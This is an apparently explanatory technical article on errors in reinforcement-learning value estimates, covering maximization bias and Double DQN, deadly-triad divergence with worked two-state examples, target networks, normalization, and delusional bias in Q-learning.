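"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN with an otherwise identical Double DQN on 49 Atari games. DQN overestimated its returns in every game, though the amount varied widely. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell when its value estimates began to rise sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

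More accurate value estimates didn't improve play in every game. DQN already played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, and in Centipede the score fell from 63% with DQN to 21% with Double DQN. Chance differences between training runs can be large in individual games, but these results show why an average improvement doesn't guarantee an improvement on a particular task.

The target network shares many errors with the network it was copied from. Immediately after each copy the two are identical, and Double DQN briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues raised the median score further by tuning the method, and one of their changes was to triple the time between copies. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran the tuned version on 57 games, it still overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents scored nothing.

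**Clipped double Q-learning.** A robot arm can move its joints by any amount, so the agent can't list all its actions and take the maximum. Actor-critic methods train a policy network, the actor, to produce actions that a value network, the critic, rates highly. The training steers the actor towards actions the critic overrates, which has much the same effect as a maximum. TD3, an actor-critic algorithm from 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values:

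r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Both critics evaluate the same action a′ from the actor and learn from the same data and target, so this is quite different from double Q-learning. The minimum is itself biased downward. If the critics' errors are normal with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lower value averages σ√((1 − ρ)/π) below the truth. This bias is 0.56σ for independent critics, 0.18σ for a correlation of 0.9, and zero for critics that make identical errors, in which case taking the minimum corrects nothing.

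The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the critics disagree, which may not match how much the actor has exploited their errors. Where the critics disagree strongly, taking the minimum of their estimates can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Rawat describes this pessimism as a tradeoff for avoiding runaway positive bias.

**Deep Double Q-learning.** In 2025, Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the 2010 method and trained two Q-functions that supply each other's targets. In their standard version, the two share every network layer except the last, and each learns from different random draws from the same replay buffer. This agent did better than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less on 42. Its overall score, averaged over the middle half of the runs, was 31% higher.

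The shared layers keep the two functions' errors correlated, and the standard version still overestimates in most games. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a version that gave each function its own network. This reduced overestimation so much that the estimated values were often too low, and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer as well lowered the values further and made the agent play substantially worse. When the functions shared only the early layers, the agent overestimated less than the standard version and played just as well.

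Part of the underestimation could come from how these agents act. They choose the action with the highest average of the two Q-values, and averaging reduces noise. In the bus-engine example, an agent using the average would pick the worse action about 32% of the time, compared with 37% using either function alone. Each function's target therefore reflects a slightly worse policy than the one the agent follows.

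### When an optimistic or pessimistic error helps

An agent tends to try actions it overestimates, and the results can correct those estimates, but it may never retry an action it underestimates. This is a reason for some optimism early in training. But maximization bias is a poor substitute for a deliberate exploration bonus. A bonus favors actions the agent knows little about, while van Hasselt and colleagues point out that maximization bias appears only after updates, when the agent seems to have learned the values.

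Whether optimism helps depends on where the noise is. Döring and colleagues describe an agent that first goes left or right and then chooses among several actions with random rewards. The left side is better on average, but if the right side has noisier rewards or more actions, Q-learning overrates it and chooses it. Double Q-learning can underrate the good actions on the left, and both errors can occur in the same task.

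Their algorithm, ADDQ, therefore adjusts the correction state by state. It estimates a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average, and uses the spread to measure uncertainty. The update moves towards double Q-learning where an action's spread is large compared with the alternatives, and stays closer to ordinary Q-learning elsewhere.

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, vary the correction over time instead. In a small test environment, a critic with Q-learning targets approached the optimal values sooner than one with Sarsa-style targets, which had to wait for the policy to improve. When they added noise to the values, the Q-learning critic settled too high and the Sarsa critic was hardly affected. They combined the two as

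target = w × (Q-learning target) + (1 − w) × (Sarsa target)

and lowered w steadily from 1 to 0 during training. This learned quickly and ended with little bias.

For robot control, where the maximum is impractical to compute, they obtain a similar effect by penalizing low estimates more heavily than high ones at first and both equally by the end. Across ten simulated movement tasks, adding this to TD3 raised the average score from 493 to 740. Adding it to SAC, another actor-critic method, raised the score from 658 to 746. The gain suggests that removing the maximum late in training, once the policy has nearly settled, does little harm. It doesn't show that overestimation itself was useful, since the early targets also speed up learning without noise.

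### Signs of the error and a test for it

Maximization bias makes the gap between Q-values and returns largest in states where several actions are almost equally good. The gap is also larger for the agent's preferred action than for a random one. Rollouts can test this if half start with a random action and half with the preferred one. If the Q-values are accurate for random first actions but too high for preferred ones, the likely cause is that the agent prefers actions whose values happen to be overestimated. If the Q-values are too high for both, inflated targets may have spread the error to other estimates, or the cause may be something else. Values that rise while the score falls, as in Asterix, are a warning sign but don't identify the cause, because bootstrapping can make values grow even without the maximum.

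An easy test uses two networks trained from different random seeds. In each state, it compares the values that the two networks give to the first network's preferred action. With the noisy bus-engine estimates, the first network's value would average 4.492 and the second's 4.224. The difference of 0.267 measures the effect of choosing and scoring with the same estimates, but only for the choice in the current state. Both networks learned from targets that contained a maximum, so any inflation they share cancels out of the comparison.

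Retraining the agent with a double target and changing nothing else, as van Hasselt and colleagues did with DQN, can detect that inflation as well. If the gap between Q-values and returns is clearly smaller in the retrained agent, that suggests maximization bias. A small reduction doesn't rule it out, because Double DQN's two networks are so closely related. The next step is to train two Q-functions that share fewer layers and less data. In Space Invaders, each such reduction in sharing lowered overestimation further.

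Splitting the training between two functions can also change how many updates each one receives, and fewer updates might reduce overestimation on their own. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by doubling the updates in Deep Double Q-learning, so that each function received as many as Double DQN's single network. Across 11 games, overestimation was still lower than with Double DQN, but the agent scored worse than it had with fewer updates.

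## Runaway values from bootstrapping on off-policy data

Maximization bias occurs only when an agent has at least two actions to choose between, but even with one action, an agent's value estimates can grow far above any possible return. This is because an update that raises an estimate can also raise the target it is moving towards. This can happen when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad.

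### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy (1997). The agent starts in s₁, moves to s₂ and stays there until the episode ends. Every reward is zero, so both states are worth 0. The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the value of s₁ as w and the value of s₂ as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

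Suppose that w starts at 1 and the algorithm updates only s₁. The target is the discounted value of s₂, which is 2γw, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w + α(2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098.

| Updates so far | Value of s₁ | Value of s₂ | Target for s₁ | Target minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.980 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 1.098 | 2.196 | 2.174 | 1.076 |
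| 2 | 1.206 | 2.411 | 2.387 | 1.181 |
| 3 | 1.324 | 2.648 | 2.621 | 1.297 |
| 10 | 2.547 | 5.094 | 5.043 | 2.496 |

Each update raises w to bring the value of s₁ closer to its target. But the target depends on the same weight and rises almost twice as fast, so the gap widens. After 100 updates, the agent's forecast for s₁ is about 11,500, even though the task never gives any reward. The same thing happens at any discount factor above ½. If w starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but even the smallest error grows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) therefore describes zero as a repelling equilibrium.

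On-policy learning prevents this because it also updates s₂, and does so far more often than s₁. Suppose the episode ends with a probability of 1% at each step in s₂, so that the agent spends 100 steps there on average. While it stays, the target for s₂ is 1.98w, slightly below the current value of 2w, and the update multiplies w by 0.996. On the last step the target is 0, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. An average episode therefore multiplies w by

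1.098 × 0.996⁹⁹ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44

and w soon settles at 0. Updating the two states equally often would not be enough. In that case, w still grows whenever γ is above about 0.84.

Removing either of the other two parts of the triad also stops the growth. A table would store the value of s₂ separately, so updates to s₁ would move its value towards 1.98, which is still wrong but finite. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and every update would shrink w by a tenth. Rawat explains why any two parts of the triad are safe together.

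With neural networks, values can run away even when the data are on-policy. *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning* (Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with another example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which the possible values for three states lie along a spiral with the correct values at its centre. The target for any point on the spiral is closer to the centre but also rotated around it, so the point on the spiral nearest the target can be further out than the starting point. Repeated updates then move the values outwards along the spiral. If the spiral winds the other way, the updates move them inwards.

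An approximator with many weights can fail too. In Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, several outer states all lead to one central state, and every reward is again zero. The linear approximator has more weights than there are states, so it could store any set of values exactly. But all the states share one weight, which counts twice as much in the central state as in the others. When the algorithm updates every state equally often, updates to the outer states push the shared weight up, and the central state doesn't get enough updates to pull it back down.

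A more flexible function approximator can also keep the values from diverging. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable parameter u to the two-state example, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values grew at first, as before, but then converged to 0. The updates to u are proportional to w², so u changes quickly once w is large. As u rises, the ratio between the two values falls towards 1, and the target for s₁ no longer exceeds its value by much.

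### How often it happens in Atari games

DQN has all three parts of the triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To find out when the triad makes values diverge, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN with 336 combinations of settings on each of 57 games, with three runs per combination and game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which is too short to reach the best possible scores but long enough to see how the values behave.

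With rewards clipped to [−1, 1] and γ = 0.99, returns must lie between −100 and 100, and realistic returns are much smaller. "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" uses the term "soft divergence" for value estimates outside this range.

The first comparison varied how the training target chose and valued the next action. In plain Q-learning, where the current network does both, 61% of runs showed soft divergence. The rate fell to 33% with inverse double Q-learning, where the target network chooses the action and the current network supplies its value. This improvement comes from reducing overestimation, since the values still come from the network being trained. With the Double DQN target, where the current network chooses the action and the target network supplies its value, the rate was about 10%. That further drop shows the benefit of taking values from a network that the latest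 update hasn't changed. Maximization bias and the deadly triad therefore add to each other, so treating only one leaves part of the problem in place.

The other settings changed how strongly each part of the triad was present.

| Setting | Target | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| Network size, from small to larger | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
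| Prioritized replay, from none to strong | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Prioritized replay, from none to strong | Double DQN | 2% → 23% |

Prioritized replay samples transitions with large errors more often than others. This moves the training data further from what the agent would see by following its policy, much like updating s₁ too often in the two-state example. A standard correction gives the over-sampled transitions less weight in the update. Runs without this correction had rates of runaway values up to 10 points higher.

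With Q-learning, larger networks diverged more often, contrary to the hypothesis that they would behave more like tables and diverge less. Network size made little difference with Double DQN's target. Larger networks still played better.

No run produced values too large for the computer to represent. Values often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter. Agents with impossible values usually played worse, but some Q-learning agents with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well because their estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best combination of settings used plain Q-learning with 10-step returns, a large network and no prioritization. The link between impossible values and poor play is a correlation across many settings, so it can't show how much of the poor play the inflated values caused.

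Consistent with the absence of unbounded runs, *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) proves that the weights of a linear Q-learner end up in a bounded region if the agent explores with a softened version of the ε-greedy policy. The proof needs no target network or other change to the algorithm. This learner's data change along with its estimates, whereas the frequency of updates in the two-state example stays fixed whatever the values do. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and a bounded region may still contain values far above any possible return.

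### Longer returns

An n-step return adds up n actual rewards before it uses an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value of the state n steps later)

A larger n gives the estimate less weight. In the two-state example, with a 1% chance of ending at each step in s₂, ten-step returns from s₁ reduce the growth per update from 9.8% to about 6.5%. The growth stops at n = 35, where the estimate's average contribution to the target drops just below w. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves more generally that a sufficiently large n prevents runaway values when a linear learner evaluates a fixed policy. The required n depends on the task, so the theorem doesn't justify any particular default such as 3 or 10.

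Longer returns also change what the Q-value predicts. The n rewards come from actions the agent took while collecting the data, perhaps long ago or while exploring. Unless the algorithm corrects for this, the Q-value estimates the return from n steps of old behaviour followed by greedy behaviour, so it can differ from the greedy policy's return even after learning has converged. The sum of n rewards is also noisier than a single reward.

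### Target networks

A target network keeps the target from moving with every update, but it doesn't necessarily stop the growth. Suppose the algorithm copies w into the target network every 100 updates and again updates only s₁. Between copies, the target stays at 1.98 times the last copied weight, and w approaches it. The weight at successive copies is about 1, 1.98, 3.92 and 7.76. Without a target network, w passes 1.98 after only eight updates, so the target network does slow the divergence.

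Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives a condition under which target networks prevent runaway values. Suppose the linear approximator is repeatedly fitted as closely as possible to a fixed set of targets, with new targets computed from each fit. If this process shrinks errors whichever sequence of greedy policies arises, then Q-learning with a target network converges whenever the interval between copies is long enough and the learning rate is small enough. A similar result holds for "soft" updates, which move the target network a small fraction of the way towards the current network at every step.

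The two-state example fails this test. If the data contain both states equally often, the best fit to the fixed targets multiplies w by 1.18 each time. A longer interval can't help, because even the best fit increases the error.

A longer interval can even cause divergence. If s₂ instead has the value −2w and only s₁ is updated, ordinary updates with a learning rate of 0.1 multiply w by about 0.70, so w converges to 0. With a target network, the updates move w towards −1.98 times its value at the last copy. With 10 updates between copies, w changes sign from one copy to the next but still shrinks in magnitude, while with 11 or more it grows. Lee also notes that either procedure can converge where the other diverges.

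Earlier proofs for target networks usually applied to a modified algorithm, such as one that cut off large values or penalized the weights. Lee's theorem covers the unmodified update, and the limit is exactly the solution that linear Q-learning is meant to find. That solution is the best fit to its own targets that the approximator can represent, but it may still differ from the true values, so rollouts are still necessary.

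### Following the full gradient

Ordinary Q-learning treats the target as a constant when it calculates how to change the weights, even though the target depends on those weights. For this reason its update is often called a semi-gradient. The full gradient takes the target's movement into account. In the two-state example, the squared error at s₁ is (2γ − 1)²w², and reducing it by half its gradient gives

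w ← w − α(2γ − 1)²w

With the same settings, this multiplies w by 0.904 at each update, so w converges to 0. Baird proposed a method of this kind along with his counterexample.

In a random environment, the full gradient is hard to estimate for the same reason as the Bellman error, because each recorded transition shows only one possible next state. Gradient temporal-difference methods avoid this problem by training a second approximator to predict the average gap between a Q-value and its target. Some of these methods have been proven to converge even with neural networks. However, the proofs concern the Bellman error, or a version of it restricted to what the approximator can represent, and value errors can be large even when the Bellman error is small.

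Methods that reduce the error by changing both the estimate and its target are not commonly used because they learn slowly. Changing both can slow the spread of reward information back to earlier states. Vincent and colleagues tried to fix this by training a chain of five Q-functions at once. Each function learns to match a target from the one before it, and also adjusts to make its own target easier for the next one to match.

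On Baird's counterexample with γ = 0.99, the ordinary method diverged while the new method converged. The new method was then combined with DQN and trained on ten Atari games for 100 million frames. Performance was measured by the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. The new method's area was 20% larger than DQN's, while an earlier gradient method reached only about 70% of DQN's area. The improvement over a stronger version of DQN was only 5%. This was the first time a gradient method had competed with ordinary ones on Atari, but the benchmark compares scores and doesn't test whether the Q-values predict returns more accurately.

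### Normalization

In the two-state example, w diverges because the feature that multiplies it is twice as large in s₂ as in s₁. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) limits such differences by shifting and rescaling a hidden layer's outputs to a standard size, separately for each input. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that LayerNorm, together with a penalty on large weights, can make learning converge without a target network or replay buffer.

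Their proof splits the possible instability into two parts. One comes from the network's nonlinearity, as in the spiral, and it disappears as a normalized network gets wider. The other comes from off-policy data. Without normalization it can be arbitrarily large, because the next state's features may be much larger than the current state's. LayerNorm keeps the feature vector's length at or below 1 for every state, whichever policy collected the data. Features can still point in different directions, which leaves a remainder of at most

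(γL/2)²

per unit of squared change in the final layer's weights. L measures how steep the activation function after the normalization can be, and it is 1 if there is no such function. A penalty that shrinks the final layer's weights slightly faster than this cancels the remainder. The theorem then guarantees convergence for every network above some finite width, provided that the weights stay bounded and the activation functions are smooth. It doesn't say how wide a particular network has to be.

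The penalty can badly distort the forecast. Take a single state that pays 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, so that its value is 100. If L is 1 and the feature vector has length 1, the theorem calls for a penalty coefficient of just over 0.245. The value then settles where the reward balances both the discounting and the penalty:

1 / (0.01 + 0.245) ≈ 3.9

Learning converges, but to less than 4% of the correct value. Gallici and colleagues warn that a strong penalty pulls values towards zero. They advise trying LayerNorm alone first and penalizing only the final layer if that fails. In their experiments, only Baird's counterexample needed the penalty, and a small one was enough. Most of the benefit there came from LayerNorm, and the penalty on its own made little difference.

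They used these results to design PQN, a version of Q-learning that has no target network and collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games and trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN. Several features besides normalization contributed to these results. PQN's data come from its current exploring policy, so they are less off-policy than data from a large replay buffer. PQN also uses a weighted mixture of shorter and longer returns, which did much better than one-step targets.

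Batch normalization, which rescales each hidden unit using its average and spread over a batch of examples, has given less consistent results. One reason, described in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), is that the actions in a replay buffer come from older policies while those in the target come from the current one, so statistics from one group don't suit the other. CrossQ, an actor-critic method from 2024, calculates the statistics over both groups together and works without a target network.

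Batch normalization often made PQN worse in Gallici and colleagues' tests, but a later study traced the failure to how they had applied it. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of PQN on 26 Atari games with ten random seeds each. PQN did badly when batch normalization used running averages from earlier batches. When batch normalization used the current batch's statistics, PQN scored 4.59, compared with 4.14 with LayerNorm. With a different loss function, both versions scored about 4.67. Gallici and colleagues' proof covers only LayerNorm, so the evidence for batch normalization is experimental.

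### More updates from the same data

Experience can be hard to collect, which is a reason to make many updates for every step the agent takes. But if the updates are unstable, the extra updates let errors grow further before new data can correct them. In the two-state example, one update at s₁ multiplies w by 1.098, while sixteen multiply it by about 4.5.

Using the stronger version of DQN, Vincent and colleagues raised the number of updates 16-fold, from one every four steps to four every step, and cut the number of frames to keep the total number of updates the same. Their chained gradient method then had a much clearer lead over DQN. The older gradient method, which had learned more slowly than DQN at the usual update rate, also overtook it. With only one update every 32 steps, all the methods performed about equally well. The choice of update method therefore seems to matter most when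 an agent reuses its data heavily. In the extreme case of training from a fixed set of recordings, the chained method achieved twice the area under the learning curve of a standard offline algorithm.

*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) adds weight normalization to CrossQ, so that the method controls the size of the network's weights as well as its hidden outputs and can make more updates per step. This stabilizes training in practice but has no guarantee like the one for LayerNorm.

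### Comparing values with the largest possible return

The cheapest test for runaway values needs no rollouts. If no single reward exceeds R, and R is positive, then no return can exceed

R / (1 − γ)

and in a task that lasts at most T more steps, the limit is R(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, having only 50 steps left lowers the limit from 100 to about 39.5. The same formulas with the lowest possible reward give a lower limit if that reward is negative. R has to include any clipping or bonus that training applies to the reward.

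Knowledge of the task often gives a much tighter limit. If the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, no value can exceed 1. Checking values against the general limit of 100 would miss most errors. In the two-state example the limit is 0, so the test detects the problem before the first update.

The test should run throughout training, on the highest and lowest Q-values in a large sample of states. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute value every 50,000 to 100,000 frames. A single check at the end would have missed many of the runs in which values rose above a million and then recovered.

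A value outside the limits is certainly wrong, but the deadly triad isn't the only possible cause. Maximization bias can build up through bootstrapping until the value crosses the limit, and action choices that no single policy can combine can also make values diverge. To separate these causes from the deadly triad, one can freeze the agent's policy and train a new value network on the same data, using the policy's own next action in the target instead of the maximum. If the values still run away, the maximum isn't necessary for the failure. One can then train on data that the frozen policy collects itself. If that stops the growth, the off-policy data were part of the cause.

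Value estimates within the limits can still be far too high. In an Atari game where the agent's discounted return is 5, an estimate of 90 passes the test, and only rollouts would reveal the error. Some implementations also clip every target at the largest possible return, which prevents impossible values but disables the test. The fraction of targets clipped is then a useful substitute.

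## Values that rely on actions no single policy can combine

A value estimate can be within the possible range and learned from noise-free data, yet still be based on behavior the agent can't carry out. This happens in delusional bias, when the maximum in the Q-learning update selects actions that no realizable policy combines.

Lu and colleagues define the error through policy consistency. Let σ assign one action to each state in some set S. The assignment is policy consistent if the policy class contains a policy π with

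π(s) = σ(s) for every state s in S

Delusional bias occurs whenever a value estimate depends on action choices that no single allowed policy could make together. It can't arise when values are stored in a table, unless something else restricts the policy.

Delusional bias differs from maximization bias, which comes from noise or other errors in the estimates being compared. It can occur in a fully deterministic task, more data won't shrink it, and it can push values down as well as up. Double Q-learning doesn't help, because its second function tests whether an action's high score was due to chance, not whether the action is compatible with choices in other states. In one deterministic task, Lu and colleagues found that double Q-learning settles on the same parameters as ordinary Q-learning.

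### A four-state example

Episodes start in s₁, and rewards aren't discounted. Action a₂ moves the agent to the next state in the sequence s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ and ends the episode when taken in s₄. Action a₁ ends the episode, except that in s₁ it leads to s₄ with probability q = 0.1. Taking a₁ in s₁ gives a reward of 0.3, taking a₂ in s₄ gives a reward of 2, and all other rewards are zero.

The approximator is linear. Each state-action pair has two features, and its value is the first feature times θ₁ plus the second times θ₂.

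| State | Features of a₁ | Value of a₁ | Features of a₂ | Value of a₂ | Greedy policy takes a₂ if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | (0, 1) | θ₂ | (0.8, 0) | 0.8θ₁ | 0.8θ₁ > θ₂ |
| s₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8θ₁ | θ₁ > 0 |
| s₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | −θ₁ | θ₁ < 0 |
| s₄ | (0, 1) | θ₂ | (−1, 0) | −θ₁ | −θ₁ > θ₂ |

The best plan is to take a₂ in every state and collect 2. But as shown earlier, taking a₂ in s₂ and in s₃ requires θ₁ to have opposite signs, so no greedy policy can do both. The agent can therefore reach s₄ only by taking a₁ in s₁, which leads there with probability 0.1. A policy that takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₄ has an average return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, the highest of any realizable policy.

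| Policy | Choices that matter | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without restrictions | a₂ in every state | none exist | 2 |
| Best realizable | a₁ in s₁, a₂ in s₄ | (−2, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Learned by Q-learning | a₁ in s₁, a₁ in s₄ | (−0.235, 0.279) | 0.3 |

The last row shows the result when the agent explores by taking each action half the time. Q-learning could not have reached the return of 2. It also fails to reach 0.5, although some setting of the parameters would achieve it.

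### How an update undercuts its own assumption

Suppose learning has reached θ = (−0.3, 0.28). In s₄, a₂ is worth 0.30 and a₁ is worth 0.28, so the greedy policy is currently the best realizable one. The agent now explores and takes a₂ in s₂.

The next state is s₃, where a₂ has the higher value, 0.3. That value becomes the target for a₂ in s₂, which currently has a value of 0.8 × −0.3, or −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises θ₁ from −0.3 to about −0.257. The target also depends on θ₁, so it drops from 0.3 to about 0.257. If the updates went on until a₂ became the greedy choice in s₂, θ₁ would be positive, and the greedy policy would no longer take a₂ in s₃.

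This update also lowers the value of a₂ in s₄, which falls with the target to 0.257. That is below the 0.28 for a₁, so the agent stops choosing a₂, which gives a reward of 2.

The target of 0.3 makes some sense, because an agent that takes a₂ in s₂ by accident can return to its greedy policy afterwards and take a₂ in s₃. But the agent can't adopt a greedy policy that takes both actions, so raising the value of a₂ in s₂ prepares it for a plan that will never be available.

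If the update for a₂ in s₂ instead uses the value of the compatible action a₁ in s₃, the best realizable policy becomes a stable result. Learning then settles at about (−0.308, 0.282), where a₂ has the higher value in s₄ and the agent earns 0.5.

A rollout from the start state would not have exposed the problem, because the agent that earns 0.3 predicts 0.279. The better agent earns 0.5 but predicts only 0.282. Both badly underestimate a₂ in s₄, which is worth 2, because four state-action pairs share θ₁. This is ordinary approximation error, which a consistent target doesn't remove.

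### Batch order, cycles and divergence

The same conflict can cause a large overestimate, depending on the order of training. Suppose the algorithm trains on a batch of transitions from s₄ until the values fit, then does the same for s₃, s₂ and s₁.

| Batch | Target for a₂ | θ₁ afterwards | Value of a₂ in s₂ | Value of a₂ in s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₄ | 2 | −2 | −1.6 | 2 |
| s₃ | 2 | −2 | −1.6 | 2 |
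| s₂ | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| s₁ | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

Each batch copies the value 2 back one more state, and the third batch overwrites the value it has just copied. At the end, the agent expects a return of 2 from the start state, which is the return of the unrealizable plan. Its greedy policy takes a₂ twice, reaches s₃, chooses a₁ and earns nothing. Shuffling the data avoids this sequence, but the updates still pull θ₁ in opposite directions.

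With a fixed learning rate, the parameter θ can oscillate forever. Take two states in which a₁ ends the episode with no reward, a₂ leads from s₁ to s₂, and a₂ in s₂ gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The approximator gives a₂ a value of 2θ in s₁ and −2θ in s₂, and gives a₁ a value of zero in both. With a learning rate of 0.25 and no discounting, an update in s₂ sets θ to −1, which values a₂ correctly at 2 in s₂ but at −2 in s₁. An update in s₁ then uses that 2 as its target and sets θ to 1, which reverses the two values. θ keeps switching between −1 and 1 as long as the updates alternate. The greedy policy always chooses a₁ in one of the two states, so it never collects the reward. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that policies can also oscillate without any bootstrapping.

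Values can also diverge. In another task from Lu and colleagues, a₁ always leads to s₁, a₂ always leads to s₂, and every reward is zero. Apart from a common scale factor and a tiny tie-breaking term, the single parameter θ gives staying in s₂ a value of 3θ and every other choice a value of θ. The greedy policy therefore always stays in its current state if θ is positive and always switches if θ is negative. The target for switching from s₁ to s₂ is 3γθ, which is based on switching once and then staying, something no greedy policy does. If the agent explores by switching 10% of the time, this target makes θ grow without limit for any γ above about 0.979. Using the consistent target, γθ, stops the growth.

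The deadly triad is also present here, and an agent that never explored would not diverge either. Freezing the policy doesn't separate the two explanations, because a policy that always stays picks the same next action as the maximum. How the agent collects data can decide whether learning is stable in similar cases. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) studies approximators with one parameter and two greedy policies, and gives cases where learning is stable if the training policy responds to the current values but not if it picks actions by coin toss.

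A reviewer of the paper by Lu and colleagues asked which of the classic counterexamples delusional bias explains, and suggested listing them. It doesn't explain at least one, the two-state example with a single weight. That example has only one action, so its choices can't conflict, but its values still diverge.

### The discounting paradox

A discount factor sets how much later rewards count toward an agent's score. Lu and colleagues found tasks in which training with a different factor from the one used for scoring gives a better policy, even though using the same factor seems the obvious choice. They called this the discounting paradox.

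In their first example, a₁ in s₁ gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to s₂, while a₂ gives 1 and leads to s₂′. In s₂, a₁ gives 1 and a₂ gives 1.2. In s₂′, both give 1. The best plan is a₁ and then a₂, for a total of 2.1. The approximator adds the same amount to an action's value in every state, so the greedy policy must take the same action throughout. Always taking a₂ gives a total of 2, and always taking a₁ gives 1.9. With 10% exploration, Q-learning settles on always taking a₁ when γ = 1 and always taking a₂ when γ = 0, even though these totals are undiscounted. In a second example, the far-sighted agent's reward can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the short-sighted agent's.

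Lu and colleagues argue that, with γ = 1, a₁ looks attractive in s₁ because a₂ could follow it. The reviewer saw no direct link between the paradox and delusional bias, and the arithmetic of the first example supports that doubt. Once learning with γ = 1 has settled, a₁ has the higher value in every state, so the maximum never picks the a₂ that would complete the plan worth 2.1. The only inconsistent target is the one in which a₁ follows a₂. Replacing it with a consistent target increases a₁'s lead over a₂ from about 0.26 to 0.49. The main cause here seems to be that three parameters have to fit six values.

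Lu and colleagues also trained DQN on four Atari games with discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99. In Space Invaders, an agent trained with 0.967 had an undiscounted score about 30% higher than one trained with 0.989. In Seaquest, the two lowest factors did best over a range of evaluation settings, while in Qbert a higher factor sometimes gave better results even when the evaluation used a lower one. These results show that the discount factor is worth tuning, but they are weak evidence about delusional bias. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) gives a simpler reason to train with a lower factor: returns over a long horizon are harder to learn. Maximization bias also builds up faster as γ approaches 1.

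### Why a known model doesn't remove the error

Approximate value iteration uses the true transition probabilities and rewards, so it can compute each target exactly instead of sampling it, then fit the approximator to those targets. But it still takes a separate maximum at each next state, and the transition probabilities and rewards don't determine which actions the approximator can combine in one policy. In the four-state example, the algorithm uses the correct transition from s₂ to s₃ under a₂, but when θ₁ is negative, the target for a₂ in s₂ still relies on taking a₂ in s₃.

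Lu and colleagues tested this on small grids where the agent starts in the top left corner. The reward is 1 in the top right corner, 2 in the bottom left and 10 in the bottom right, where the agent can stay and keep collecting it. With γ = 0.95, the best policy on the 4 × 4 grid has a return of around 150. The approximators were linear, with four random features on the 4 × 4 grid and five on the 5 × 5 grid. Approximate value iteration and Q-learning produced policies with zero return in nine of ten trials on the smaller grid and all ten on the larger one. A version that allowed only consistent choices came close to the best possible return, so good policies were available.

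However, as Su and colleagues point out, the consistent version uses the approximator only to restrict the policy and keeps its values in a table. It therefore avoids both ordinary approximation error and delusional bias, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the zeros.

### Do larger networks avoid the conflict?

Every approximator of fixed size rules out some combination of choices, so a larger network can't remove the problem altogether. Lu and colleagues argue this using the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points on which a class of functions can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. With two actions, a policy gives a yes-or-no answer in each state about whether to take a₂. So if the policy class has VC dimension d, then for any d + 1 states, at least one combination of actions lies outside the class.

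The VC dimension is finite for both linear approximators and networks that use the common ReLU activation function. It is d for a linear approximator with d features, and it grows no faster than W × L × log W for a ReLU network with W weights and L layers.

The restriction can be severe for small approximators. With two actions, 100 states and a VC dimension of 10, there are about 10³⁰ possible policies, and the class contains at most 2 × 10¹³ of them. Conflicts can also arise among fewer than d + 1 states. The four-state approximator has two features, but choosing a₂ in s₂ conflicts with choosing a₂ in s₃.

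The argument shows much less about large networks. It proves that some combination of choices is impossible, but not that the training targets ever rely on such a combination. A network with millions of weights may be able to make any combination of choices on all the states in its replay buffer.

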